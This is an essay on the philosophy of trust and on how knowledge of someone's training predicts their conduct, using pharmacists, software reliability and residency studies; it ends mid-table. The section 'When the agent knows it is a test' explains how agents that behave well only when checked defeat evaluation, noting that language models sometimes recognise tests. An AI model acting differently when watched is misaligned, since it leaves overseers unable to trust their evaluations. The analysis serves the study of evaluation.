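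For Holton, this counts as trust because of the attitude with which she relies on them. He calls it the participant stance, the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible, and in cases of trust it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. People can adopt it for practical reasons, such as wanting the class to work well together. So the widow could decide to trust Owen because it would do a shy boy good, without considering his parents.

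Katherine Hawley thought the stance was too broad. Her partner might come to rely on her for dinner every night and regard her as a responsible person, though she has never agreed to cook and doesn't want it to become a matter of trust. If there is no dinner one evening, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed. Hawley's own account requires a commitment. Someone who always packs too much lunch and lets a colleague eat the leftovers has made no commitment, but if the two come to plan their lunches together, the colleague can fairly expect an apology when there is no lunch to share.

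Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, and relying on them accordingly. No upbringing could commit Owen to looking after a dog he has never heard of, so the widow can't trust him to do it until he agrees. Once he has agreed, she also has to believe that he will keep his word, and his upbringing is as good a reason to believe that as any other.

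Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves trained rescuers. A navy ship sinks, leaving the officers fairly safe in lifeboats and the enlisted men struggling in the water. The rescuers are committed to saving officers first, but one enlisted man trusts them to ignore that commitment and feels betrayed when they honour it. The rescuers presumably did what the navy had taught them to do. Anyone who knew their training could have predicted their conduct, but that would not have made the man any less bitter.

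Karen Jones gave feeling a larger role. In 1996 she described trust as optimism that the other person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter at hand, together with the expectation that they will be moved by the thought that one is counting on them. She thought this optimism was partly an emotional attitude and could be justified where a belief would not be. So a widow who warms to Owen on hearing about his family might be justified in trusting him before she could defend a prediction that he will be reliable.

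Jones later dropped goodwill from her account because the term was too narrow if it meant friendly feeling and "a meaningless catchall" if it covered conscientiousness and everything similar. On her later view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Children mostly learn to do this at home, if they learn it at all, so the change seems to make upbringing more relevant.

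### Hieronymi's trusting belief

In *The Reasons of Trust* (2008), Pamela Hieronymi disagrees with Holton about the student in the circle. If the student falls while doubting that the others will catch her, she entrusts her body to them without fully trusting them. Hieronymi gives the example of a woman who has agreed to meet a man for dinner. She hears that his friends are celebrating elsewhere that night and doubts that he will come, but she goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears the story, he is struck less by her decision to "trust" him than by the doubt she had to overcome.

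Fully trusting someone to do something requires believing that they will do it, and only reasons that bear on whether they will do it can support that belief. Trust may be useful, kind or good for the relationship, but these benefits do not show that the person will do it. They can be reasons to hand someone the car keys, but the more one needs such reasons to do so, the less one trusts the person.

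Hieronymi, however, doesn't think that just any evidence of reliability can support trust. Suppose an accused friend says that she is innocent. Someone who calculates from her record of honesty that she is probably telling the truth is treating her "like a good thermometer". If he is wrong, he will be disappointed, but he can't complain of betrayal. Even believing that she is a trustworthy person isn't quite enough, because a trickster might believe that about his victim and simply exploit it.

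Hieronymi's tentative solution starts from how people know what they will do. Someone who intends to go to a lecture at noon expects to be there because the topic is interesting and the speaker is a friend, and she assumes that she will act on these reasons. She doesn't infer it from her past attendance. Trusting another person may similarly mean relying on their reasons, above all the reason one gives them by relying on them, while assuming that they are competent and mean well.

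The widow would then reason that the dog will die without its injections, that Owen knows this and knows she is counting on him, and that he will therefore give them. What she has heard about his upbringing supports her assumption that he is the sort of person who acts on such reasons. If she reasoned instead that 95 per cent of farm boys look after dogs properly, she would be relying on him as she would on a thermometer. The distinction is real but hard to apply, since the same person can have both thoughts within a minute, and Hieronymi admits that her suggestion is sketchy.

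### Baker's accused friend

Judith Baker argued in 1987 that trust and belief relate differently to evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that trusting a friend can require ignoring evidence of the friend's guilt, whereas believing something doesn't require ignoring evidence against it.

Suppose a charity accuses its treasurer of taking money, and the bank records seem to support the accusation. She tells her oldest friend that she didn't do it. He replies that he used to put the chance that she was honest at 98 per cent but, given the records, now puts it at 40. He may have calculated correctly, but he plainly doesn't trust her. To trust her, he would have to take her word and assume that the records have an innocent explanation nobody has found yet. Most people would think better of him if he did. So it seems that trust between friends should resist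 some evidence, which no theory that ties trust to the evidence can allow.

A defender of the evidence accounts can say that the friend knows more than the charity does. After thirty years he has a great deal of evidence of the treasurer's honesty, and one set of bank records shouldn't overturn it. This explains many real cases, but not all. A biographer might have read every letter the treasurer ever wrote and know everything the friend knows. If the friend should still be more confident than the biographer, his extra confidence doesn't come from evidence.

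The defender could add that the friend owes the accused woman loyal conduct but no particular belief. He can find her a lawyer and refuse to gossip while privately keeping an open mind. But Hieronymi says of her own accused friend that she wants to be believed rather than given the benefit of the doubt, and the same applies here. Hieronymi still wouldn't accept friendship itself as a reason to believe her. She suggests in a footnote that evidence may affect trusting beliefs in unusual ways because they don't rest on ordinary evidence, but she doesn't develop the point.

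Baker's argument seems strongest for a first accusation between people who know each other well, and much weaker in other cases. If the widow comes home and finds a ring missing, Owen's mother will say that he couldn't have taken it, because she knows how she brought him up. The widow might forgive her for saying so, but should not reason that way herself. Nothing Owen does now can change his upbringing, so someone who lets it outweigh every later fact about his conduct will never find out if she was wrong about him.

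### Whether checking drives out trust

Critics of the evidence accounts often object that these accounts abolish trust. If the widow's confidence in Owen should match the evidence, and the best evidence comes from watching him, then she should install a camera in the kitchen. But the critics argue that monitoring him this way would mean she no longer trusted him, so anyone who followed these accounts perfectly would stop trusting altogether.

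Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, turn the intuition behind this objection into a theory in which trust comes in degrees. The degree depends on how good a result the truster expects, given its probability and its value to her, and on how little monitoring she intends to do. Monitoring is any time or money she spends to check whether the other person is succeeding and to step in if not, such as the three hours a week a professor spends supervising a doctoral student. The paper also cites Arnon Keren, who holds that a reason for trusting someone is also a reason against monitoring them.

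The theory of Loi and colleagues also shows where the objection goes too far, because it distinguishes monitoring someone during a task from having evidence of past success in similar tasks. The widow can telephone three people whose dogs Owen has looked after, if there are any, and then leave him alone for the month. The evidence accounts require her to have reasons, which she can have before she leaves. Furlong's economic agents would stop checking once another check was no longer worthwhile. Gambetta's definition concerns what she expects of Owen before she can monitor him, or regardless of whether she ever can. Baier, too, allowed for infrequent audits.

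The objection does succeed against a careless version of the probability view. A probation officer may be 99 per cent sure that a man will be home by ten because the man wears an electronic tag, but the officer doesn't trust him. Trust depends on the probability that the man would come home if nobody were watching, and the tag provides no evidence of that. Constant checking therefore has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. If a manager counts the till every night, a shop assistant's long record of honesty is weak evidence of what he would do without the counts, so the manager never acquires a good reason to stop. Surprise checks avoid some of this problem, because on most nights the assistant doesn't know whether anyone will count.

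Checking may also change how the person behaves. Gambetta himself observed that trusting someone can produce the behaviour that the trust seems to presuppose, which was the purpose of Pedro's fifty pesos. If so, the probability that Owen will behave well isn't fixed, because it depends partly on how the widow treats him.

Knowledge of how someone was formed largely escapes the objection, since the widow learned about the farm without watching Owen for a minute.

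Paul Faulkner's objection is more basic, because it would apply even if nobody checked anything. He says that trust "can demonstrate a wilful insensitivity to the evidence", and that we don't really trust a person if we believe they will do something only when we have evidence that they will. Demanding evidence on each occasion may spoil trust, but having it doesn't. Faulkner's claim seems right about a husband who believes his wife was at work only when he has seen the receipt from the canteen, but wrong about one who has plenty of evidence that his wife is honest and never thinks about it.

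### Trust and credulity

The opposite worry is that accounts that loosen the tie between trust and evidence may fail to distinguish trust from foolishness. On such accounts, the widow could trust Owen by deciding to, by feeling optimistic, or by disregarding bad signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may still be hopeful, but he lost his trust years ago. It is hard to explain what he lost if trust is a kind of optimism.

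Jones recognized the danger, and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that trust "gives rise to selective interpretation, which means that one can be fooled". A trusting widow who hears that Owen was out at midnight will suppose that he was walking the dog. Jones takes selective interpretation to be part of what trusting is like. That description is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help the widow tell whether she is interpreting Owen charitably or being fooled.

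Holton's account is most open to objection where trust consists in believing someone. He thinks that a person in doubt can decide to trust a friend to speak truthfully and can come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable, because a rational person would have to give it up once he saw that he held it only because he had decided to trust, and that this decision had nothing to do with whether it was true. The objection does not apply to the student in the circle, because falling is an action, and a person can have good reasons for an action even if he doubts it will succeed.

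That difference answers much of the credulity objection. The widow may reasonably entrust Owen with the garden to give him a start, even though she doubts him, and she is not credulous if she knows what she is risking. She would be credulous if she came to believe the dog was safe because she wanted to help him. This means Holton must give up his claim about belief but can keep his account of the circle.

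Hawley and Hieronymi are better protected, because both require a belief that the person will come through, and a belief can be well or badly supported. Neither says much about how much support is enough. Hieronymi suggests that people may need no positive reason to think others trustworthy, only the absence of reasons against it, which is close to Baier's minimum standard. Fricker would call that gullibility, at least when it comes to taking someone's word. Their disagreement matters most for strangers with no track record, such as Owen. The required evidence should probably depend on the stakes, as it does on the probability view, with almost none needed to trust a stranger's directions and rather more to leave him alone with the insulin.

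It is also easy to be too trusting of claims that someone had a good upbringing. People like to think well of a neighbour's friends, the neighbour wants the boy to get the job, and the widow can't easily find out what happened at the farm.

### Who admits the farm as evidence

Only a few of these writers would exclude Owen's upbringing altogether. If Faulkner holds to his complaint, he has to exclude it from what he calls affective trust, because it is evidence, and trust that depends on evidence is at most predictive. Hertzberg would say that the widow who takes Owen because of his parents is merely relying on him. Holton allows trust to rest on Owen's upbringing but doesn't require it.

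Gambetta and the economists treat the farm as evidence like any other, so the widow has to weigh it against whatever she learns later. Fricker and O'Neill also count it as evidence, but neither would accept it as a substitute for attention to Owen himself. Hardin would use it only where it shows what Owen wants from the widow, and Hawley only to judge whether he keeps his commitments.

Hieronymi's account needs some support for the assumption that a trusted person is competent and well-meaning, and knowledge of how that person was formed could provide it. Such knowledge perhaps fits most naturally with Nancy Nyquist Potter's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Potter treats full trustworthiness as a virtue, so that one can count on the trustworthy person "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". Knowing how someone was formed is an obvious way to learn what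 sort of person they are. But knowing about someone's childhood does not establish that they have a virtue, and the same upbringing may produce one careful child and one careless one. None of these philosophers specifies how much weight evidence about upbringing should get.

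## How knowledge of formation supports a prediction

A hospital manager who hires pharmacists has to give their training some weight, even if it is unclear how much. Suppose she has two applicants in a country with no licensing exam to test them. Ruth studied at a college whose graduates the hospital has employed for decades. Ines comes from an agency that takes people on without asking where they trained. The manager can ask a colleague to double-check some of their prescriptions for a while, but she mainly wants to know how they will fill the ones nobody checks.

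### From a record to an act

The manager has seen only a record of Ruth's formation. To predict Ruth's conduct, she infers from the record what happened at the college, then what disposition Ruth acquired there, and then what Ruth will do with a new prescription on a busy Friday.

The record of an agent's formation may be false. Baier pointed out how easily people fake certificates. More often the record is true but lacks detail, like a pilot's certificate that omits how many attempts the holder needed.

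An accurate record may also be a poor guide to the formation. The syllabus lists forty hours on dosage, but perhaps the lecturer was ill that spring and a substitute showed films. No one records everything that shapes a student. Ruth may have learned more about honesty from seeing a teacher admit a mistake than from the module on ethics.

Even if the manager knew exactly what happened at the college, she could be wrong about Ruth's disposition. Two students can take the same classes and turn out differently, and it takes research to find out how often that happens. Ruth may also have picked up shortcuts in her last job. Or the college may have taught her to count carefully only when a supervisor is near, which a supervisor watching her could not distinguish from always counting carefully.

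Even careful pharmacists make mistakes at the end of a fourteen-hour shift, or when a manufacturer's new packaging makes two drugs look alike.

If the manager gives each of her three inferences a 95 per cent chance of being right, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all three are right is about 86 per cent. The other 14 per cent is the chance that at least one is wrong, which would undermine her reason for expecting good work from Ruth. It isn't the chance that Ruth is a bad pharmacist, since someone with a forged diploma may still be careful.

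If the manager watched Ruth at work, she would not need to rely on Ruth's record or college, but she could still be wrong about Ruth's disposition or how Ruth would handle the next prescription.

### Screening off

If the manager knew Ruth's disposition completely, including how likely Ruth was to make a mistake in every possible situation, knowing that the college formed that disposition wouldn't improve the manager's prediction. In symbols, P(error | disposition, formation) = P(error | disposition).

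Philosophers say that in such cases the disposition "screens off" the formation from the conduct. The term comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who used it for two events with a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, a cause screens off the correlation between two events when they are uncorrelated given that cause. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together because low air pressure causes both, and someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. An intermediate link in a causal chain can also screen off, and Ruth's disposition is such a link between her college and her work.

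*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a man called Arthur who believes a famous geologist's surprising claim about rocks but doubts an equally surprising one from a delinquent teenager. When a speaker sets out the whole argument, Arthur can judge the argument itself, and the speaker's identity matters much less.

So knowledge of formation substitutes for direct knowledge of the disposition, and it is most useful when the manager has little other evidence. It helps her a great deal on Ruth's first morning and much less after ten years of good records, at least for the kinds of prescription those records cover.

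Even when we know an agent's disposition, knowing how it was formed is rarely worthless for prediction, because nobody knows a disposition completely. *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (Sober and Steel 2013) points out that a cause may fail to screen off earlier causes from its effect when it is incompletely described. Suppose a manager knows that Ruth is careful. If her college taught students to be careful about doses but never to ask about allergies, the manager can predict more by knowing about the college too.

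### Three hundred prescriptions

With some made-up numbers, the manager can calculate how much knowing Ruth's college helps predict her errors. Suppose every pharmacist is either sound, making a serious error in 1 in 100,000 prescriptions, or unsound, making one in 1 in 100. Two per cent of the college's graduates are unsound, compared with 50 per cent of the people the agency sends.

A colleague now double-checks the first 300 prescriptions that each woman fills and finds no errors. The probability that an unsound pharmacist fills 300 prescriptions without an error is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. For a sound one it is 0.99999^300, or about 0.997. The manager then uses Bayes' rule to update the chance that each pharmacist is unsound, multiplying the earlier chance by 0.049 and dividing by the total probability of a clean run.

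For Ruth this is (0.02 × 0.049) / (0.02 × 0.049 + 0.98 × 0.997), or about 0.1 per cent. For Ines it is (0.5 × 0.049) / (0.5 × 0.049 + 0.5 × 0.997), or about 4.7 per cent.

The manager calculates an expected error rate by averaging the error rates of the two kinds of pharmacist, weighted by how likely each kind is. For Ruth, before any checks, this is 0.02 × 1/100 + 0.98 × 1/100,000, or about 2.1 in 10,000.

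| | Chance that she is unsound | Expected serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, no checks | 2% | 2.1 |
| Ruth, 300 clean checks | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Ines, no checks | 50% | 50 |
| Ines, 300 clean checks | 4.7% | 4.8 |

In this example, Ines would need about 388 clean prescriptions in a row before the manager should trust her as much as she trusts Ruth on Ruth's first morning, because the manager knows about Ruth's college. Checking Ruth is still useful, since 300 clean checks would cut her expected error rate to a tenth of its starting value.

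The expected rate of 2.1 in 10,000 is an average over the two kinds of pharmacist, and neither kind has it. If Ruth fills 200 prescriptions a day, that rate is about one serious error a month. But the manager faces a 98 per cent chance that Ruth makes one about every two years and a 2 per cent chance that she makes two a day. This makes it easy to check which kind she is, because an unsound pharmacist's errors would usually show up within a day or two.

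Under Bayes' rule, the manager must also revise her opinion of Ruth when Ruth makes mistakes. If Ruth makes a serious error on her very first prescription, the chance that she is unsound jumps from 2 per cent to 95 per cent. If the error comes after 300 clean checks, the chance is about 50 per cent. Ruth's college training gives the manager reason to trust her at first, but her record can soon outweigh it. Owen's mother doesn't reason this way, because she would go on believing in her son whatever turned up in his pockets.

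### When the agent knows it is a test

So far the manager has assumed that pharmacists work the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose instead that unsound pharmacists can tell when a colleague will double-check a prescription, and take as much care with it as sound ones do. A clean run of 300 is then equally likely from both kinds, so the manager learns nothing from it. The chance of being unsound stays at 2 per cent for Ruth and 50 per cent for Ines. When nobody is checking, the manager should expect 2.1 errors per 10,000 prescriptions from Ruth and 50 from Ines, as she did before she started.

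Much less than this is enough to spoil the test. If only one in ten unsound pharmacists can spot a check, Ines's chance of being unsound after 300 clean prescriptions is about 13 per cent instead of 4.7. More checks of the same kind can never bring it below about 9 per cent, because they rule out the unsound pharmacists who make mistakes under observation but not those who can spot a check. Language models sometimes recognise tests too, and researchers have measured how often some of them do.

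Medical researchers have a milder version of the problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize drug trials, warns them not to conclude from "zero events detected" that a drug is harmless. They should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A drug can't hide its side effects on purpose, but researchers can miss insomnia if they never ask patients about sleep.

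When checks fail like this, knowledge of formation may be the only way left to tell Ruth from Ines, which is a strong reason to want it. But if the hospital got the manager's 2 per cent figure by double-checking earlier graduates' prescriptions, unsound graduates would have passed those checks too, and the true figure could be far higher. She can trust the figure only if it comes from work that earlier graduates did when they thought nobody was looking.

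### The rule of three

The manager's calculation needed a starting estimate for each woman. A well-known statistical rule doesn't require one. If something has never happened in n trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. The probability that a pharmacist with an error rate of p fills n prescriptions without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

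After 300 prescriptions without an error, the manager can be 95 per cent confident that a pharmacist's error rate is at most 1 in 100. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has been harmed. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 60 operations can say only that the risk of death is probably below 5 per cent.

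"95 per cent confident" here means only that if the true error rate were 1 in 100 or worse, a run of 300 without an error would turn up at most about one time in twenty. The probability that a particular pharmacist's error rate is that high also depends on what the manager knew beforehand, which is why the manager put it at 4.7 per cent for Ines and 0.1 per cent for Ruth after identical runs.

Prior knowledge can greatly change the upper bound on a risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The paper then starts from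 the old agent's risk and assumes a 95 per cent chance that the new agent is less than five times as dangerous. With the same 167 patients, the upper bound is 0.11 per cent. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one, and a chemist who doubted this would have no reason to accept the lower figure.

They also argue that choosing a high estimate to be on the safe side can make people less safe. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the test's false-positive rate was estimated with the rule of three, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent. With a more realistic rate, based partly on what experts knew about the test, it was 5.3 per cent. The cautious estimate overstated the false-positive rate, which made a positive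 result look less alarming.

The manager could make the same mistake. Suppose that, to be careful, she assumes even sound pharmacists make a serious error in 1 prescription in 1,000. If Ruth then gets her first prescription wrong, the chance that she is unsound rises only to 17 per cent instead of 95, and the manager may well keep her on.

The made-up numbers also hide a weakness in the manager's method, because she assumed only two kinds of pharmacist. If 10 per cent of Ruth's fellow graduates were a third, mediocre kind who make a serious error in 1 prescription in 1,000, each of them would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 prescriptions without one. The checks would therefore barely change the probability that Ruth is mediocre, and her expected error rate after them would be about 1 in 10,000, five times the rate in the table. Three hundred checks are good at catching terrible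 pharmacists but do very little to distinguish good ones from mediocre ones.

### Why testing can't reach very low rates

To show by the rule of three that Ruth's error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have to check 300,000 of her prescriptions and find no errors. At 200 a day, that is about six years' work. A pharmacist whose true rate was exactly 1 in 100,000 would meet the standard but have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

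The problem is much worse for systems where a failure kills hundreds of people. Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't an absurd demand, since a critical system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

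Littlewood and Strigini ask what a tester can conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If she starts with no idea how reliable it is, in a sense they make precise, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. She would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

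A tester who is already confident in a program needs less testing to reach a given level of confidence, because she starts close to it. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to be 50 per cent confident that it will run for a million more. In one of their examples, she must have given the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised her confidence by only four percentage points.

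Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from ordinary testing theory. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest become increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also report that in some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which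 the earlier testing could not have caught.

Adding a second checker helps less than it seems to. If Ruth and a colleague each missed a dangerous dose 1 time in 100,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same one only 1 time in 10 billion. Engineers hoped for something like this when they had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were presumably hard for everyone. Two graduates of one college may also make the same mistake because the same lecturer taught it to them. The similarity that lets the manager learn about Ruth from earlier graduates also makes them less useful as checks on her.

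The argument depends partly on how fast cases come in during real use and how fast testers can run them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing instead of over a million years. A developer can also run many copies of a language model at once, and 300,000 test questions are not unusual. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after two decades and agreed that faster computers had made far more testing possible. They thought the main doubts by then were about whether the test equipment and the marking could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit for all systems, though others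 had cited their paper for one.

### Where the 2 per cent comes from

If testing can't establish a very low failure rate unless the tester starts with strong beliefs, one obvious source for those beliefs is how the system was made. Aviation authorities had taken roughly this approach with software. Their standard, DO-178B, set no numerical target for software errors because no method of estimating them was good enough, and instead gave guidance on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was far from adequate for the risks, and in 1993 they worked out how much evidence of reliability a development method's past successes provide.

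If nobody knew anything about a method beforehand, and all n of its products so far have succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of failure. By the same formula, if the hospital had started out knowing nothing about the college, it would have had to employ 48 graduates, all of them sound, before the manager could put the chance that Ruth was unsound at 2 per cent.

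Someone also had to find out that those 48 graduates were sound. An unsound pharmacist is almost certain to make an error in 1,000 prescriptions, so checking 1,000 from each graduate, or 48,000 in all, might be enough to rule out the worst. To show by the rule of three that each graduate's error rate was below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have needed 300,000 prescriptions without an error from each, or 14.4 million in all. Butler and Finelli make the same point about engineering methods, saying that no experiment can establish that a method reliably produces systems with extremely low failure rates.

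So the manager's knowledge of formation depends on evidence of other people's conduct. She trusts Ruth because of the college, and she trusts the college because of what its earlier graduates did. Their conduct is evidence about Ruth only if she is like them in the ways that matter. Relying on the college still saves work, because the hospital gathered the evidence once and can use it for every later graduate.

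It is hard to decide which graduates are enough like Ruth to base a prediction on. Suppose the hospital has employed 500 graduates of the college, of whom 10 were unsound, which is the manager's 2 per cent. Ruth took the evening course, and of the 25 evening graduates among the 500, two were unsound, which is 8 per cent. The evening graduates resemble Ruth more closely, but even if they were no different from the rest, a group of 25 would include two or more unsound graduates about one time in eleven. Narrowing the group makes the match closer but the estimate less reliable, and there is no formula for how far to narrow it. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in software. They asked whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that controls it in flight, and if so how similar, and they knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity.

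In 2011 they added that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, and only indirectly evidence about how often it will fail. The distinction seems to matter for people too. Everyone miscounts pills occasionally, so the question about Ruth's counting is how often she gets it wrong. Whether she would sell morphine out of the back door may be closer to a yes-or-no question, and if she wouldn't, she won't however many chances she gets. A good upbringing may therefore be better evidence about the morphine than about the counting, but to know how much better, we would have to find out how many people with that upbringing had turned out to be thieves.

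An engineer can trust a new bridge without a record of 48 identical ones, because she can calculate the loads and build in a margin. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for much ordinary engineering, where the theory is well tested and a structure that can bear a heavy load can usually bear a lighter one. Software lacks this continuity, so one unusual combination of inputs can cause a failure even if millions of others did not. The engineer's theory also rests on how earlier structures behaved, but a good theory lets her learn from structures quite unlike the one she is building. Nobody has a theory nearly as good of how colleges make pharmacists, so the manager has to go by graduates who resemble Ruth.

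The developer of a language model has many cases to study but few agents. One model can answer more questions in a week than Ruth will fill prescriptions in her life. But all its copies have the same parameters, so for this purpose they count as one graduate. The developer may have trained only a handful of earlier models and probably changed the training data or method for each, as if the college had graduated one student a year and rewritten its syllabus each time.

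## How well upbringing and training predict conduct in people

The hospital manager's figures for Ruth's college were invented, but real ones exist for some doctors. In the United States, obstetricians spend four years after medical school in a residency, a period of supervised hospital work. In *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*, Asch and his colleagues (2009) tested whether some of these programmes produce better obstetricians than others. They used records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 programmes. For each programme, they calculated how often its graduates' patients had a major complication, such as a tear, a haemorrhage or an infection, after adjusting for the mother's health, the doctor's experience and other factors. Then they sorted the programmes into five groups by complication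 rate.

A woman had a 10.3 per cent risk of a major complication if her obstetrician had trained in the best group of programs, against 13.6 per cent if the obstetrician had trained in the worst group. In a town with 1,000 births a year, that is a difference of 33 women. This is a large difference for something a patient can find out with a phone call, but 103 women would still have a complication if every obstetrician in town had trained in the best group.

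A new obstetrician's own record takes a long time to become as informative. Suppose she delivers 120 babies a year and the hospital wants to know whether her true rate is 10.3 or 13.6 per cent. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a good doctor and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a poor one, it needs about 570 deliveries, or nearly five years of her work. The manager learned much more about Ruth from 300 prescriptions, because unsound pharmacists in that example made a thousand times as many errors as sound ones.

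The researchers grouped the programmes by their graduates' complication rates and then compared the groups on those same rates, which weakens the study's estimate of the gap. On average a programme had only about 39 graduates in the data, so some programmes may have ended up at the top or bottom because of who happened to enrol. Programmes with low rates of one complication also had low rates of the others, so the ranking is unlikely to be just noise in the records. But this doesn't rule out luck in enrolment, since a few gifted doctors would lower every rate.

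*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers 97 studies, only one of which linked where practising doctors had trained to how their patients fared. Researchers have since reported similar links. *Current trend of accreditation within medical education* lists a Dutch study of obstetric training and complications, and others that connect a doctor's residency with how conservatively the doctor treats patients and how much the treatment costs.

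Medical school seems to matter less. *Assessing Residents' Competency at Baseline* covers 1,795 new residents tested between 2002 and 2012. The school they had attended accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in their overall scores and less than 1 per cent for teamwork. Knowing a new resident's school would therefore narrow the range of scores to expect by only about 2 per cent. But a test at the start of residency may miss differences that show up later with patients.

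### Training, selection and setting

Graduates of some programmes may do better for at least three reasons. The programme may have made them better doctors (training), or it may have admitted people who would have been good doctors anywhere (selection). Its graduates may also get jobs in good hospitals, where experienced nurses and well-run wards prevent complications whoever is in charge of the delivery (setting).

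Asch and his colleagues tried to separate selection from training by using the doctors' scores on licensing exams, which they typically take near the start of residency. If good programmes simply admitted stronger students, adjusting for the scores should have changed the rankings, but it barely did. Asch concludes that either residency teaches the skills that matter or the exams don't measure clinical ability. Complete scores were available for only 74 per cent of the doctors. The scores also can't show whether a programme's interviewers were good at picking calm and conscientious people.

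There is better evidence that residents learn something during training. The studies in the systematic review mostly show that patients do better as residents progress, and selection at entry can't explain improvement in the same residents. But the review also found that, under dedicated supervision, residents' patients mostly did about as well as those of fully trained doctors. Someone who looked only at these outcomes could conclude that the residents had already learned to work safely on their own, when a senior doctor was catching their mistakes.

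Patient outcomes also differ between hospitals. *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* compares 13,650 matched pairs of colon cancer patients, with one of each pair treated at a hospital in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings and the other at an unranked one. Within 30 days, 2.13 per cent of the patients at ranked hospitals had died, against 3.68 per cent at the others. Among patients who developed complications, 6.6 per cent died at ranked hospitals and 10.5 per cent at unranked ones, which suggests that ranked hospitals were better at noticing complications and responding to them. However, *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* notes that some studies have found no clear advantage for ranked hospitals. Where ranked hospitals do have better results, the reason may be that they hire better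 surgeons. The best way to separate the doctor's effect from the hospital's would be to follow doctors as they move between hospitals.

Asch asks why a patient should care whether her obstetrician started out good or became good during training. The difference doesn't matter when she is choosing between two doctors in the same town, but it does when circumstances change. If selection explains the good results, a programme that becomes less selective will lose them even if it keeps the same teachers. If training explains them, a new programme could copy the syllabus and expect similar results. If the setting explains them, a graduate who moves from a famous hospital to a small clinic will no longer achieve them.

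### Validity coefficients

Employers face a similar question when they choose between applicants, and psychologists have studied for about a century how well different measures predict job performance. They usually report a validity coefficient, the correlation between applicants' scores on a measure and how well they later do the job, mostly as their supervisors rate it. A coefficient of 0 means the score is useless for prediction, and 1 means it ranks applicants perfectly. If the coefficient is 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above average.

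If two applicants are picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score turns out to be the better worker is one half plus arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between scores and performance. This assumes that both follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. At r = 0.4 the chance is about 63 per cent, against 50 per cent for a coin toss.

For two decades most psychologists took their figures from a summary that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists those figures beside the team's revised ones, and some of them appear below. The fourth column is a low estimate that about nine workplaces in ten should exceed, and the last column comes from the formula above.

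| | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
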